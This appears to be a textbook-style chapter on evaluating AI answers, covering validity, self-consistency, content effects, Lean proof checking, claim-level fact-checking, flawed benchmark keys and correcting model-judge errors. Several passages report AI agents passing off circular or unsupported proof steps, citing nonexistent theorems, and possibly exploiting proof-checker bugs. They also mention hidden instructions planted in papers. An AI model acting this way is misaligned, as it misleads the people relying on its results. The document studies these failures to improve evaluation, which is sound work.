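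These bridge principles are all norms for believers. The cheddar argument is invalid whichever of them is right, and would be even if logic had no bearing on what anyone should believe. The principles matter more for judging whether a speaker is being unreasonable, where the hardest case is the author who expects a mistake.

### One hundred claims at 99% each

In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson described the *preface paradox*. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes them all, but she writes in the preface that some mistakes must remain. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable.

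The arithmetic explains why. If the book makes 100 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

She should be confident of each claim and also think it more likely than not that at least one is false. The figure for the chance that all the claims are true assumes they are independent. That chance would be 0.99 if they all came from one source that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, and zero if exactly one claim were bound to be false.

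A bridge principle for degrees of confidence avoids the paradox. A claim's uncertainty is the chance that it is false. The logician Ernest Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If an argument has two premises that are each 99% likely, its conclusion must be at least 98% likely. With 100 such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the rule sets no minimum for how likely the conclusion must be. The author can therefore doubt that her whole book is true without breaking the rule.

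Mathematicians have been in her position. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof thousands of pages long. Tanswell and Berg write in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even the mathematicians who worked on the proof believed it contained many errors, but were confident that experts could easily fix them all. Most of their colleagues accepted the theorem.

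The same reasoning applies to long answers from a chatbot. If an answer lists 100 facts about cheese and ends by warning that some may be wrong, a judge shouldn't mark the warning as a contradiction. One false item in the list also doesn't affect the other 99. But in a 100-step calculation where each step depends on the one before, a single false step can make the result wrong. For the calculation to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time. A judge therefore needs to know which claims the conclusion depends on, as well as how many claims there are.

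### When a model contradicts itself

An answer has a logical fault if it includes both the statement that the cheddar contains bacon and the statement that it is free of meat. It is less clear how to judge the two statements when they come from separate conversations.

Suppose that in 10% of conversations a model says the cheddar contains bacon, and in the other 90% it says it doesn't. Two conversations picked at random will contradict each other 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). At least one answer in each contradictory pair is false, so at least 9% of all the answers are false. We can work this out without examining the cheese. Agreement between answers is much weaker evidence, because a model that gave the same false answer every time would never contradict itself.

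Each answer in this example is consistent on its own. The model behaves more like someone who is unsure and guesses than like someone who has changed her mind or forgotten what she said. A judge marking one answer should ignore what the model said elsewhere, but a user deciding whether to rely on the model should ask the question several times.

Changing a question is a harder test of consistency than repeating it. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that the language models of the time often filled the gap in "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested much better models by asking, in separate conversations, whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. On 13% of the pairs, GPT-4o-mini systematically tended to answer yes to both questions or no to both, and it often gave plausible arguments for each answer.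 For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned at length before answering, the figure was 0.04%. Leading models have therefore become far more consistent on simple comparisons, though this kind of test cannot find a contradiction within a long report.

### Valid or merely believable

People find it hard to judge whether an argument is valid separately from whether they believe its conclusion. "Everything made from milk goes off. Cheddar goes off. So cheddar is made from milk" sounds fine but is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that lettuce is made from milk. "Everything made from milk is a vegetable. Cheddar is made from milk. So cheddar is a vegetable" is valid but sounds wrong. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

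Psychologists call this a *content effect*, and language models show it too. Natarajan's *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?* reviews experiments in which Dasgupta and colleagues gave models newly written problems whose answers they could not have seen in training. Some problems fitted ordinary beliefs, some used invented words ("If vuffs are bigger than feps, then feps are smaller than vuffs") and some contradicted common knowledge by making puddles bigger than seas. The models did best on the believable problems and worst on those that contradicted common knowledge.

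One of the tasks was the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, in which people decide which cases to check to find out whether a rule holds. If the rule is that skydiving clients must have a parachute, people need to check the clients who are skydiving and those without parachutes. Models, like people, did better with this rule than with an arbitrary one about the words on cards.

In 2025, Leonardo Bertolazzi, Sandro Pezzelle and Raffaella Bernardi looked inside language models for the cause of the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by its plausibility. They found that models represent validity and plausibility with similar patterns of activity. Pushing a model's activity towards "plausible" made it more likely to call an argument valid. The content effect was larger in models where the two patterns were more alike, and separating the patterns reduced it. This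 is good evidence that the models confused the two properties. Someone who asks a model whether an argument is valid can guard against this confusion by replacing the subject matter with letters or invented words and asking again.

Natarajan considers whether the content effect could instead be a sign of genuine reasoning, since people show it too. He uses three conditions that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot set for following a rule rather than merely behaving as if one did. The rule-follower must act in a social environment, treat the rule as making some answers correct, and have been trained by examples, reward or punishment. Natarajan thinks models meet the first condition because people prompt them and respond to their answers, and the third because training rewards some outputs and penalises others.

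Natarajan argues that they fail the second. A language model trained in the Middle Ages on texts that say the Sun goes round the Earth would show content effects that fitted those texts. He thinks it would stick to its training even if Galileo presented his evidence. Studies of model editing find that models fail to revise related beliefs after an edit, so if Galileo edited the model to put the Sun at the centre, it might still say that the Sun went round the Earth.

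The example doesn't support Natarajan's conclusion that genuine reasoning is impossible in principle for such models. Most medieval people also got their astronomy from the texts and teachers around them. Editing a model's weights is very different from persuading it, and a person whose brain a surgeon had altered to change one belief might be just as incoherent. The content effect is also an odd place to look for signs that a model respects the rules of logic, since the effect consists in breaking those rules when a conclusion sounds wrong. Proudfoot's conditions are more useful for judging whether a model deduces anything than for judging whether its argument is valid.

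### What a proof checker certifies

A computer can check validity without any content effect if someone writes the argument in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, lists what remains to be proved and updates the list after each step. Users can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but a proof is complete only when none are left. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the result.

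A proof checker such as Lean catches mistakes that a reader might miss. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues set an AI agent to work on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it solved nine. In many failed attempts, the agent put the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this didn't help. An argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid, so a judge who tested only for validity would pass it. In other attempts, the agent relied on supposedly well-known theorems that did not exist. Lean accepted none of these attempts as complete proofs, because each gap was still marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

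The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too, because the version Kumar used had a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs to pass both checkers, and that one had been fixed a week before anyone reported the other.

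Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours and have since added stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new checker, con-leche, which AI models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. Some trust is still needed, because the proof assumes that a standard set theory is consistent and the official kernel checked the proof. Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

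### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the statement it is given. Lean's own manual warns that a successful check means something only if the formal statement matches what people intended. Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. A programmer might write that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, with $n \geq 3$,

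$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody can prove it. The correct version requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than zero.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more worrying. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean within hours. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, explained that Erdős had published two versions of the problem. Aristotle had proved the easier one, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder version from the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős had misstated the problem when he repeated it in 1997. The proof is correct and answers a question that Erdős published, but a proof checker cannot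 determine whether he meant to ask that question.

The person who translates a problem into Lean can also make a mistake. According to Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 because of an error in its formal statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a similar problem with the word "density", which means the share of the whole numbers that belongs to a set. For some sets this share never approaches a single value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use a lower density and an upper density. The agent's first proofs of two Erdős problems used ordinary density. The researchers then changed one statement to lower density and the other to upper density, and the agent solved the corrected versions as well.

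Sometimes the only way to find out what a problem means is to ask the person who posed it. The same agent solved one of the mathematician Ben Green's problems for real-valued functions, but Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it was valid.

Researchers have found some ways to guard against proving the wrong statement. When Tsoukalas and colleagues had an AI model translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean, they required the agent to prove first that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms. Epoch AI had Bloom read every statement that its software had translated for a test of open problems. Each proof in that test must also pass a program that compares it with the approved statement, so a model cannot succeed by proving a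 different one.

### How much computers have checked

Proof checkers can now verify proofs far beyond what a person could check alone. One recent result concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces. The original Hirsch conjecture said that moving between any two corners of a polyhedron along its edges never takes more steps than its number of faces minus its number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and getting from one corner to the opposite corner takes three steps. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needed about 5% more steps. The *polynomial* Hirsch conjecture allowed many more steps, as long as some fixed polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions set the limit.

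In November 2026 OpenAI disproved that too. Huiberts reports that the smallest shape in the proof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, so nobody could test it by counting steps. She had not looked at the proof when she wrote, but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that AI has produced major results in all areas of mathematics. Breitner's con-leche also helped mathematicians check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month.

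Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups tested the logic of an existing human proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate a proof of about 15,000 pages into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints and forgotten conditions, but 34 departures from the published proof were more significant. The largest involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians had correctly expected that there would be errors and that the theorem would still hold, though this error took more than a simple correction.

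The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. If a definition picked out the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. This is a good argument against most mistakes, but the theorem could still be proved if a definition were so loose that it let in groups that don't belong.

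Buzzard also warns against reading too much into Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Anyone judging such a paper has to read the formal statement and then check that the code runs, which can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory.

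### Whether a checked proof justifies belief

Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof written by a language model can never provide proper mathematical justification, however reliable models become. They compare such a proof to a test that can show a number is prime with any desired probability short of certainty. The test may be less likely to be wrong than a long human proof, yet mathematicians don't count it as a proof. A model may also have learned concepts that differ from ours in cases nobody has tried, which is a version of the plus/quus problem.

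Tanswell and Berg don't think Lean solves this, because a model may also have translated the proof into Lean. The translation might prove something trivial, add an assumption or be circular. Someone could even hide instructions to the model in a paper to get a false proof accepted. So people would have to check the translation, and Tanswell and Berg think they would do it badly, because they lose concentration when mistakes are rare.

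The computer scientist Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, has a good reply: if people have already stated the theorem formally, the model's unreliability doesn't matter, because the kernel will reject a bad proof. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry". People then need to check only the statement and the definitions behind it. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a couple of lines, but the classification needs thousands, so Tanswell and Berg's worry about tired human checkers is more serious for the classification.

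Someone could still object that the result is only very probably right. But human proofs also depend on correct calculation, as Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 about an early computer-assisted proof. Tanswell and Berg answer that mathematicians share a biology and a culture, which makes their mistakes more predictable than a model's. This is a reason to be careful with a model's informal proofs, but it gives much less reason to doubt its formal proofs, because the proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

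Their objection is stronger when it concerns understanding. Huiberts had good reason to believe that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false, but she could not have learned why from the certificate alone. A one-word answer and a link to the Lean code are enough for a student who asks a chatbot whether the conjecture is true, but millions of lines of correct code could still be a bad answer if the student asks for an explanation.

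## Checking an answer against the facts

Somebody asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is, and gets this reply:

> It opened in 1889 for the World's Fair in Paris. It is about 300 metres tall, and it was the tallest structure in the world until the Empire State Building opened in 1931.

The reply is grammatical and makes no argument to test, so a judge has to check the facts about the tower to assess it further.

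### What makes a claim true

The minimal account of truth takes one line:

> "P" is true if and only if P.

Any sentence that says something definite can replace the letter. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" is true if and only if the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. The first half of that statement is about a sentence and the second half is about a tower, though both use the same words. The difference is clearer with two languages: "La tour Eiffel a ouvert en 1889" is true if and only if the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. The logician Alfred Tarski argued in the 1930s that a satisfactory definition of truth for a language must imply every statement of this form.

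Philosophers raise two problems with this schema, neither of which affects how to mark a claim about a tower. The first is how much the schema leaves out. Correspondence theorists want to add an account of how a true sentence fits the facts. Deflationists think there is hardly anything to add, and that we need the word "true" mainly for remarks like "Everything in the guidebook is true", which let us endorse all the guidebook's claims without repeating them. The second is that the schema needs some restriction, because "This sentence is false" would otherwise be true if and only if it was false.

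The second half of the schema contains nothing about how confident the model was, how many websites agree or what the judge already believed, so none of these can make the claim true. Consensus theories reject this because they explain truth through agreement. The second half also contains no method for finding out when the tower opened.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The judge should first settle what the question asked. The tower is 330 metres tall with its antennas and about 300 without them, so "how tall" has two reasonable readings, and choosing one before reading the reply is safer. The date can matter too, since the tower was 324 metres tall until it got a new antenna in 2022. Suppose the judge decides that the user wanted its current height, antennas included.

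The next step is to split the reply into claims that can be true or false separately, with a name in place of each "it":

1. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.
2. The Eiffel Tower opened for the World's Fair in Paris.
3. The Eiffel Tower is about 300 metres tall.
4. The Empire State Building opened in 1931.
5. The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure in the world until the Empire State Building opened.

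The judge then looks up each claim, preferably in a source that got its information independently. Ten websites that copied one another provide no more evidence than one. Claims 1, 2 and 4 are true. Claim 5 is false, because the Chrysler Building was taller than the tower by 1930.

Claim 3 is vague. "About 300" covers 305 but not 400, and English sets no exact cutoff between them. The judge has to choose a tolerance that suits the user's purpose. A tolerance of 10% of the true height might do for a school quiz, and 300 is just inside that limit. A drone pilot would need a stricter one.

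Splitting an answer can also hide a mistake. A careless judge might split the end of the reply into "The Eiffel Tower was once the tallest structure in the world" and "The Empire State Building opened in 1931". Both are true, but the judge has dropped the word "until" and the error with it. Dropping "because", "if" or "only" can hide errors in the same way. Shared names can also hide a mistake, since a biography that mixes up two people called John Smith may contain only sentences that are true of one or the other.

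The reply also omits ticket prices, but nobody asked about them. An omission matters if the user asked for the missing information or if leaving it out will mislead the reader. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, gives the example of a weather forecast that does not mention a hurricane. Listeners will infer that there won't be one, so the forecast has misinformed them even if every sentence in it is true. Another of his examples is a man who boasts of a permanent job without mentioning that his employer is almost bankrupt.

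### Contradicted, unsupported or incomplete

People often call a chatbot's false claims *hallucinations*, but researchers define the word in incompatible ways. Van Deemter compares their definitions for programs that turn a database entry into a sentence. Dušek and Kasner call it a hallucination when the output doesn't follow from the entry, and an omission when the entry doesn't follow from the output, as when the output leaves out a restaurant's low prices. Ji and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the entry, from *extrinsic* ones, which the entry neither supports nor contradicts. Their scheme doesn't cover omissions.

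| Output | Relation to the entry | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An Italian restaurant" | Too weak | Omission | No category |
| "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Too strong | Hallucination | Extrinsic |
| "A veggie restaurant" | Independent | Both | Extrinsic |
| "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Contradictory | Both | Intrinsic |

Dušek and Kasner's categories do not distinguish the last two outputs, and Ji and colleagues' categories do not distinguish the middle two. Van Deemter proposes classifying outputs by the logical relations in the second column, which distinguish all four.

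None of these schemes measures whether a claim is true. If the restaurant changed hands last week and the database is out of date, "Norwegian" could be true and "Italian" false. A claim can be supported but false, like the out-of-date closing time on the museum's website, or true but unsupported, if the chatbot adds a correct fact that its source doesn't contain. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), a test of how well models explore databases, counts only true but unsupported claims as hallucinations, to check whether models were reciting facts from their training. The rate was zero for most models and below 5% for the rest, which is good evidence that they were not reciting but doesn't show how often they said false things.

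*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) separates misreading a document from what it calls fabrication, which is answering questions about things that don't exist. Granite-4-Tiny, a small model, fabricated answers to 96.3% of such questions when it had about 128,000 tokens of documents to search. A user who sees a "hallucination rate" therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

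Most questions to a chatbot have no database entry to check the answer against. For these, van Deemter suggests asking whether the output is true instead of whether it follows from the input, and whether it is informative enough instead of whether it covers the input. He doubts that either question always has an objective answer, for example when the output is a political essay. He also warns against reading figurative phrases literally, such as "wall-to-wall sunshine" in a weather forecast. In a trial with advertisements, his team encouraged annotators to accept "This place has an amazing atmosphere" because it would be hard to prove false in court. That rule is sensible for adverts, but a judge who applied it to a chatbot's medical advice would accept a lot of unsupported reassurance.

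### Three ways of scoring

The simplest way to score an answer is *exact match*, in which a program compares the output with a recorded answer character by character. It gives the same result every time and works well for multiple-choice letters and short numbers. But if the recorded answer is "330 metres", the program marks "330 m" wrong unless someone has also listed that form as acceptable.

*Matching to a reference answer* is more flexible because a person or a language model decides whether the output means the same as the *reference answer*, the one recorded as correct. The two methods overlap in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions in over 100 subjects. Epoch AI classifies about 80% of the questions as exact-match and the rest as multiple choice. Yet according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a language model, o3-mini, grades the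 answers, and the results vary slightly with the choice of judge.

Some software instead measures how closely the output resembles a reference text. Resemblance is a poor substitute for meaning, because "The tower opened in 1889" and "The tower opened in 1899" differ by only one character. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that differences in fidelity between models were up to 28 times smaller in automatic similarity scores than in human ratings.

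If the reference answer for the Eiffel Tower is "1889 and 330 metres", a judge who only compares the reply with it will miss the mistake about the Empire State Building. *Claim-by-claim verification* would catch it. The best-known version, FActScore, splits a text into the smallest possible claims and checks each one against a source. The reply would score 80% if the judge accepts "about 300". A reply of only "It opened in 1889" would score 100%, though it answers only half of the user's question. Researchers mostly use FActScore for narrow tasks such as biographies, where one source covers most of the claims.

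Evaluators can catch omissions by splitting the reference answer into claims. Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain*, tested this on 546 questions about legal and tax documents. They extracted the claims an answer needed, and gave 2 points if all of them were present, 1 if some were missing and 0 if any was wrong. They also measured the share of the reference answer's claims that the output contained, nesting some claims inside others to preserve implications that a flat list would lose.

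A basic system gave 96 complete answers, 427 partial ones and 23 incorrect ones. One of Kulkarni and colleagues' own systems gave 200, 334 and 12. Both systems omitted necessary points far more often than they got them wrong. But because the reference answers were terse, Kulkarni and colleagues checked only whether necessary claims were missing or wrong. An unnecessary false claim, like the one about the Empire State Building, would not count against a model. Catching both omissions and false additions requires splitting both the reference answer and the output into claims.

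Checking each claim can fail even when the answer has been split into claims well. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) built a checker that links every claim in an output to evidence in its source, then uses a small model only to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. On text that stayed close to its source, the checker found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a full language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, was 52.2%, barely better than the 50% that guessing would give. Kumar and colleagues attribute this failure to paraphrase, because a summary may state a fact from the source in words that the small model does not connect with it.

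The unit of counting also changes the result. Chatbots that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish something harmful under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models did this. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate as a share of packages mentioned, 5.02%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 3.63%. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate as a share of all responses, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests.

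### A current test of factual knowledge

AA-Omniscience v1.1 tests models on 3,000 open questions, without a search engine or other tools. The main set is private so that developers cannot train on it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists two measures for it. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. The hallucination rate, which uses "hallucination" in yet another sense, is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining.

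The test's index subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones and counts an "I don't know" as zero. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 28. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 30% (12 of the 40 questions it didn't get right), and its index is 48. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on the test when Artificial Analysis (2026) published results in October, also scored 48, though its mix of answers may have been different.

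For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis revised some of the original questions because they were ambiguous or wrong, and removed others that had become too easy. Models scored about two points lower on average. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis also made its grading more robust on several tests, and scores rose slightly without any change to the models.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A reference answer is itself a claim, so it can be false. If the reference answer for the Eiffel Tower's height is still 324 metres, the grading will penalise a model that gives the current height and reward one that gives the outdated figure.

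Test keys contain many such errors. MMLU, for years the standard multiple-choice test of models' knowledge, covers 57 subjects from law to virology. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues had experts recheck a sample of its questions, which they released as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Leading models now score over 90% on MMLU, so small differences between their scores may reflect which of these errors they reproduce.

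Humanity's Last Exam, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was meant to replace such tests. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes two stages of expert review and a period of public review. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that published research conflicted with about 29% of the recorded answers. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

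*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a forum post by Metacelsus, discusses a disputed question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer was oganesson. Physicists have only made a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, so on nearly every day of 2002 there was none on Earth. Chemists also expect it to be a solid at room temperature, not a gas. Metacelsus thinks the question writers were aiming for "gotchas" more than for depth.

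The way the organisers chose questions probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. Scale AI and its partner accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and the writers were competing for prize money. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 and leaves 190 questions with correct keys. If all 50 faulty questions get through, they make up 21% of the test, up from 5% of the submissions.

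It is unclear who should settle such disputes. FutureHouse checked questions using its own research software and human experts, then released a smaller set that had passed. The exam's organisers did their own check and put the error rate at 18%. They had also offered a reward for finding errors, but according to Scale AI, the organisers themselves decided which reports were valid.

The largest recheck comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists review all 2,500 questions, had several leading models try each one eight times, and left the final decision to experts inside the company. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two teams had independently proposed repairs, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Many of the faults were in the wording of the question, so 1,143 is not the number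 of recorded answers that were wrong.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may come from the way the exam was revised, because the experts consulted models' answers when they looked for faults. But Zhai and colleagues also found that errors in a question or its answer key were strongly associated with how confident the models were. This suggests that reviewers could find bad keys with little effort by first checking the questions where several models confidently give the same answer and the key marks it wrong.

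The organisers have since produced their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Opus and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for the new answer key and does not name the people who rechecked it. If a tenth of its answers were still wrong, a perfect expert would score about 90%, and nobody could tell how much of a model's shortfall came from its own errors.

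### What a model judge needs to see

Experts are slow and expensive, so most tests with open-ended answers use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the outputs of another. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot searched three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A model judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

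Giving a judge the source improves its accuracy more than switching to a better judge does. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a collection of claims that people had already labelled, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

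A reference answer helps when a question has one right answer, but it can hurt when many are acceptable. For news summaries, a judge that saw a correct reference summary but not the article did no better than one that saw neither. Seeing the article improved the judge's precision, but also showing it the reference cancelled 82% of that improvement. The judge presumably treated differences from the reference as errors, though two good summaries of the same article can include different facts.

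Bad verdicts can also make answers worse if a model acts on them. In one experiment, a model's answers initially met 84% of the user's requirements. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the task, they met 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no advice, they met 87%.

### True reasons that don't help

A judge with every relevant document can still check the wrong thing about an answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Their assets are over the $100,000 limit, and they also own a home they could live in. Either fact disqualifies them. Gemma-4-12B explained that the office had turned them down because of their assets, and cited the correct regulation. But if the family spends down its savings and applies again, it will be turned down because of the house.

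Every claim in that explanation may be true, so checking the claims one by one would miss its fault, which is an omission. When several rules independently block a request, an explanation is useful only if changing the facts it mentions would get past all of them. Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules, including those for food stamps and student aid, into programs that could test this exactly. In six of the seven, when two or more rules blocked a request, mentioning one correct reason almost never gave the applicant a way to succeed.

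Three model judges then rated 2,800 explanations that 20 models had written for such cases. Each judge gave one mark from 1 to 5 for whether the reasons were correct and another for whether acting on the explanation would work. Arunkumar measured how well the marks separated useful explanations from useless ones using *AUROC*, which is how often a random useful explanation outscores a random useless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

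| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC of the correctness mark | AUROC of the outcome mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Most explanations did give a true reason, so high marks for correctness were not necessarily mistakes. But the marks barely distinguished explanations that gave a true reason from those that didn't (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The judges seem to have passed almost anything that sounded right. Asking the judges about the outcome worked very well for two of them and only moderately for the third, and only the exact programs showed which judge was the weak one.

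Arunkumar's test of usefulness is lenient, since an explanation passes if any change to the facts it mentions would succeed, even a change it never suggests. When three of the smaller models told people what to change, the suggested changes worked in only 59% to 64% of the cases that had passed the test. Asking for every rule that blocked the request was a more effective remedy, and it raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had clear room for improvement. A grader can also test whether an answer is useful by writing down what the user will do with it and asking whether that would work.

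### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model judge marks 800 of 1,000 answers as correct. Reporting an accuracy of 80% would be a mistake unless the judge is perfect. To estimate the true accuracy, evaluators have to measure how often the judge errs on answers that people have already marked.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening in 1978. Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers. The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The share it passes overall, $p$, is made up of right answers it correctly passes and wrong answers it lets through:

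$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If the judge passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, then $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.60$, so

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} \approx 0.73$$

Of 1,000 answers, about 727 are right, and the judge passes 691 of those. It also passes 109 of the 273 wrong ones, so it passes 800 in total.

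This judge overstates the accuracy of most models. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is about 89%, and above that it reports too low a figure. A model whose answers were all right would score only 95%. The judge also shrinks the differences between models, because it multiplies each one by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which here is 0.55. If one model is truly 10 points more accurate than another, their scores will differ by only 5.5 points.

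The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, since the judge's error rates are estimates too. If they come from 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 64% to 82%. Marking more answers with the same judge would narrow it only a little. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 answers that people marked, so it would help more to have people mark additional answers.

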